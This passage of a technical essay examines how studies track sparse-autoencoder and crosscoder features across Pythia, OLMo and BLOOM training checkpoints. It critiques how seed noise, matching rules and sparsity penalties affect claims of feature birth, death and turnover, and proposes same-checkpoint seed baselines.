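In a crosscoder, each feature has one activation per token, shared by all checkpoints, and a separate decoder direction for each checkpoint. Features therefore don't need to be matched between checkpoints, but each must have the same firing pattern throughout. If a feature of the model responds only to "man" early in training and to all nouns for people later, the crosscoder needs two features to represent it, and gradual broadening can look like one feature fading and another appearing. The shared activation also combines information from every checkpoint, so a pattern that only the later model computes can still help reconstruct the earlier model's activations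 and appear to be present in both.

### Births and deaths of features

Stecher and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints, from the random initial weights to the final step, 143,000. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair features at neighbouring checkpoints by the correlation of their activations over 20,000 tokens, and accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. They count a feature as alive if it fires on at least 0.5 percent of the tokens. An unmatched feature is a birth if it is newly alive and a death if it is no longer alive, and an unbroken chain of matches is a lineage.

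The study defines persistent carriers as lineages present in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Its main result is that 73 percent of the 51 persistent carriers in Pythia-160M and 59 percent of the 49 in Pythia-410M were already present by step 1,000, less than 1 percent of the way through training.

#### Could seed noise produce this turnover?

Each SAE had very little training, only 4,000 steps on batches of 64, or 256,000 activations (an appendix gives 128,000 tokens). With 49,152 features and 32 firing at a time, the average feature in Pythia-160M fired on at most about 170 training tokens. The smallest amount of training that Ghosh and colleagues tested was about 20 times as large, and even then BatchTopK features rarely matched those of a longer-trained SAE. Requiring features to be alive helps, because it keeps only about 1 percent of the dictionary, and features that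 fire often recur more reliably.

Chaining matches across checkpoints magnifies any noise in the matching. A feature must be matched five times in a row to be traced from step 1,000 to the end of training. In Pythia-160M, 43 percent of the features that fired most broadly at step 1,000 (the top quarter by entropy of firing pattern) survived to the end, compared with 0.6 percent of those that fired most narrowly (the bottom quarter). Five independent matches would give about the same figures if each succeeded 84 percent of the time for the broad features and 36 percent for the narrow ones. If two seeds at the same checkpoint matched at those rates, the whole difference in survival could arise even if the model never changed.

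The survival rates are also hard to reconcile with the number of carriers. Pythia-160M had 3,198 live features at step 1,000. A quarter of those is about 800, and 43 percent of that quarter would be about 340 lineages that last to the end. Yet the study reports only 37 carriers present at all six checkpoints. Carriers may have had to meet a condition missing from the stated definition.

The birth counts are better evidence of real change. The study counts a birth once for every token on which the new feature fires. Pythia-160M has 1.29 million births between steps 0 and 1,000, 0.15 million between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and an average of 0.02 million in each of the four later comparisons. Seed noise should add roughly the same number to every comparison, regardless of the steps between checkpoints, so it can't easily explain a fall of more than fifty-fold. The counts include only births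 the study calls confirmed, and may leave out some unmatched features. They are evidence of an early burst of change, but not of how often any particular kind of feature survives.

Removing the carriers doesn't answer the question either. In Pythia-160M, it raised the model's loss by 0.90 nats, compared with 0.57 for removing a similar group of less persistent features, and the confidence intervals overlap. The gap was clearer in Pythia-410M, at 0.52 against 0.14. But features that recur across seeds also contribute more to reconstruction, so removing a group selected by repeated matching should raise the loss more even if the group's persistence came only from the SAEs.

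Stecher and colleagues also ran a control with a larger SAE training budget, but they give figures only for layer 11 of Pythia-160M. Training on 1.28 million tokens left 38 live features there instead of 37, so short training is probably not why this layer has so few. The result is not evidence about turnover elsewhere, because layer 11 has no carriers and 1.28 million tokens is still only a quarter of the smallest budget in Ghosh and colleagues' study.

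Layer 11 shows how to confirm a change in the model without relying on an SAE. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, its live features fell from 612 to 39. The activations themselves also changed, with the average length of the activation vector rising from 62 to 99 and the largest single value falling from 108 to 15. But the SAE had failed as well, because replacing the activations with its reconstruction at the end of training made the model perform worse than replacing them with their average. The missing features may therefore still exist in a form that the SAE could not capture.

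#### Firing patterns and directions

At step 1,000, the carriers' firing patterns already correlated strongly with their final patterns, but their decoder directions were close to random relative to their final ones. Stecher and colleagues conclude that a feature's function settles before its direction. The comparison favours that result because the matching rule selects lineages for correlated firing but not for similar directions. Short SAE training could also leave decoder directions poorly determined. The cosine between the decoder directions of matched carriers from two seeds at step 143,000 would show how closely directions agree when the model is the same.

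### Top-ten lists from a crosscoder

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) rank features by their effect on subject-verb agreement. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations changed sharply. For Pythia, one crosscoder covers the checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens.

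The ranking score is the indirect effect of setting a feature to zero, measured by the change in the log probability of the wrong verb form minus that of the right one. Bayazit and colleagues approximate it with integrated gradients in ten steps, average over prompts, and keep the ten highest features at each checkpoint. They then compute each feature's relative indirect effect (RelIE). For two checkpoints,

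RelIE = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

A RelIE value near 0 means that the feature matters only at the first checkpoint, and a value near 1 means that it matters only at the second. With three checkpoints, each gets a share of the total. A Pythia feature for the singular noun "woman" has shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34, while one for prepositions has 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. In an ablation test on pairs of Pythia checkpoints, RelIE had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the relative effect of removing each feature, compared with 0.79 for a measure based on decoder lengths.

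RelIE can change even if the features keep the same order. If every effect doubles because the model becomes more confident, every feature's score rises from 0.50 to 0.67. RelIE also hides reversals because it uses absolute values. A feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at the next scores 0.50, as if its role had stayed the same.

The published annotations allow a rough estimate of the overlap between checkpoints. For Pythia, they list 24 distinct features across the three checkpoints. If each checkpoint contributed ten, two checkpoints share two to three features on average, which gives a J of 0.11 to 0.18. The 20 features listed for BLOOM imply an average of 3.3 to 5 shared features. Two random lists of ten would share 0.006 features on average. The overlaps are far above the uniform null, but most of each list changes between checkpoints.

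Bayazit and colleagues interpret the change as a shift from detectors for particular word endings to more abstract grammatical features. Part of the change could be existing features becoming broader, since a crosscoder has to split such a feature into an early one and a late one.

Some of the histories do seem to hold up in a second dictionary. Bayazit and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on only the 1-billion and 4-billion-token checkpoints. Four features there have descriptions that closely match features in the three-checkpoint crosscoder, and we can compare their RelIE for the same two checkpoints:

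| Feature description | Two-checkpoint crosscoder | Three-checkpoint crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ans" | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Singular nouns after "this" | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Singular "woman" | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The values are fairly close. But these are the features that both crosscoders found, and others on the two-checkpoint list have no obvious counterpart.

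The same method can compare tasks within one checkpoint. For BLOOM, Bayazit and colleagues compared the top-ten lists for number agreement in six languages. The lists overlapped more at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, especially for languages in Latin script. Most of the overlap between Hindi and the other languages came from features for punctuation and parentheses, which might also rank high on tasks unrelated to agreement. Lists from such tasks would be a better baseline than 0.006.

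### What a shared index costs

He et al. fitted one dictionary to the unembedding rows of 32 checkpoints. Each token has one code per feature across all checkpoints, but a feature is active at a given checkpoint only if the code times the length of the feature's decoder vector at that checkpoint exceeds a threshold. A feature can therefore appear or fade during training while keeping the same index.

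Sharing the index reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. On Pythia-160M, a shared dictionary with 8,192 features explained 78 percent of the variance and used about 204 features per row. Separate dictionaries of the same width explained 73 to 82 percent, depending on the checkpoint, but used 925 to 1,150 features per row. The shared dictionary saves no parameters over 32 separate ones because it has an encoder and a decoder for every checkpoint. It also distorted the model's predictions more than the explained variance suggests, adding 3.76 nats per token to the loss at the last checkpoint. A wider dictionary for Pythia-1B added only 0.23 nats per token.

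The larger drawback is that a feature's history depends on which checkpoints the dictionary includes. In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24 percent of features were strong early in training and then decayed. When He and colleagues fitted a new dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onward, the share was 0.02 percent. In the main dictionary, it was still 25 percent when they counted only those later steps, so the drop came from leaving out the checkpoints near the initial weights, not from the shorter time span.

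Top-k overlap is one of six measures that He and colleagues use to find when the unembedding changes most. They take the 10 percent of features with the longest decoder vectors at each checkpoint (or the top 256, if that is more) and compute one minus the Jaccard overlap between neighbouring checkpoints. Together, the six measures place the period of greatest change at steps 512 to 1,621 in all three Pythia models. To test whether the changes coincide, the null shifts each measure's timeline separately, which preserves the size of every change. The p-value was 0.005 for the two smaller Pythia models, 0.04 for Pythia-6.9B, and 0.12 for the corresponding window in OLMo-2-7B. These results are evidence about timing, but they don't show whether the top features changed more between checkpoints than they would between two dictionaries for the same checkpoints.

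The timing also matters for the lists in *Crosscoding Through Time*. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so this window runs from about 1 billion to 3.2 billion tokens, almost exactly between Bayazit and colleagues' first two checkpoints. Their ranking score depends on output probabilities, which the model computes with the unembedding. In an experiment by He and colleagues, keeping Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 1,000 and replacing only the unembedding with the final one raised accuracy on subject-verb agreement from 0.80 to 0.93. A change in the unembedding could likewise alter a feature's indirect effect without any change in the layer where the crosscoder found it.

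### Two seeds at the same checkpoint

Low overlap between SAEs trained separately on two checkpoints is evidence that the model changed only if it is lower than the overlap between SAEs trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds, under the same matching rule. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a researcher trains several SAEs at an early checkpoint and several at a late one, ranks 1,000 candidate features from each, and keeps the top 50. The table gives averages over pairs of SAEs.

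| | Two seeds, same checkpoint | Two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Listed features with a partner in the other SAE | 30 | 22 |
| Partners that are also on the other list | 22 | 15 |
| Partner share | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Share of partners that make the list | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Jaccard | 0.28 | 0.18 |

Two seeds at one checkpoint already differ on 56 percent of the list, so training does not account for all of the 70 percent difference in the last column. If chance accounts for one shared feature, the overlap between checkpoints is (15 − 1)/(22 − 1), or 67 percent of the way from chance to the same-checkpoint level. Most of the further drop in overlap comes from missing partners, because the share of features with a partner falls by about a quarter, while the share of those partners that are also on the list falls by only 7 percent. The model's features, or the way the SAEs divide them, therefore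 changed more than the ranking did. If two seeds at one checkpoint had also shared only 15 features, the J of 0.18 between checkpoints would not be evidence of change.

The researcher needs to measure the reference agreement between seeds at both checkpoints, because it may be lower early in training, as it is for a model with random weights. The prompts used to rank features also have to vary in the same way between seeds as between checkpoints. If the two seeds use the same prompts but the two checkpoints use different ones, the reference will be too high.

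Shuffling the checkpoint labels among the SAEs gives a permutation test, as with circuits from different conditions. The test needs at least four seeds per checkpoint to reach a p-value below 0.05.

The other designs need different references:

| Design | Reference with little or no change in the model |
|---|---|
| One SAE for all checkpoints | Rank again on fresh text at one checkpoint, and repeat the study with an SAE trained on the other |
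| New SAE at each checkpoint | Several seeds at each checkpoint, with the same matching rule |
| SAE continued from the previous checkpoint | Continue training for equally long on the old checkpoint |
| Crosscoder | New seeds, and a crosscoder on two checkpoints only a few steps apart |

Published studies have mostly used repeated fits for purposes other than comparing feature lists. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with three more seeds for Pythia-160M and two for Pythia-410M, and report that the number of carriers varied by at most 12 percent. Matching the carriers between seeds would be more informative, because two seeds could each yield about 50 carriers with none in common. Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder with three seeds and averaged the reconstruction statistics, which doesn't show whether the top ten features were the same. He and colleagues compared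 the timing of the change across fits and found that 20 of their 21 Pythia dictionaries selected the same window, while the other selected an adjacent one. This agreement makes the date of the change more credible than the history of any one feature.

### Base and fine-tuned models

The same four designs apply when the second checkpoint is a fine-tuned version of the first. Bayazit and colleagues cite 2025 work by Minder and colleagues and by Baek and Tegmark that used crosscoders for such comparisons.

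The training penalty can make a crosscoder feature look specific to one of the two models when it is only weaker in the other. Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoders add a cost proportional to the length of each feature's contribution at each checkpoint. Suppose a feature fires alone, always with the same strength, and should contribute a vector of length A. The crosscoder then chooses the length u that minimises

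(A − u)² + λu

which is A − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, true lengths of 5 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned model become 4 and 0. The feature seems to have vanished, although fine-tuning only weakened it. He and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for large contributions, so it puts less pressure on strong features, but it can still remove weak ones.

Separate SAEs avoid this shrinkage but bring back the matching problem, and the result may then depend on the similarity measure. Stecher and colleagues predict, but have not tested, that fine-tuning will rotate decoder directions and leave the firing patterns of their carriers intact. If so, many features would appear lost when matched by decoder cosine, but few when matched by activation.

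Masip and colleagues' analysis of a simplified linear model suggests when a list for an old task should change. If the new training data never activates a feature, the feature's direction receives no gradient and does not change unless weight decay shrinks it. The largest changes occur when the old and new tasks use the same features in conflicting ways. A list for a task unrelated to the fine-tuning data would therefore be a useful control. A similar drop in that list's overlap would suggest that the cause was the SAEs or a general change in the model.
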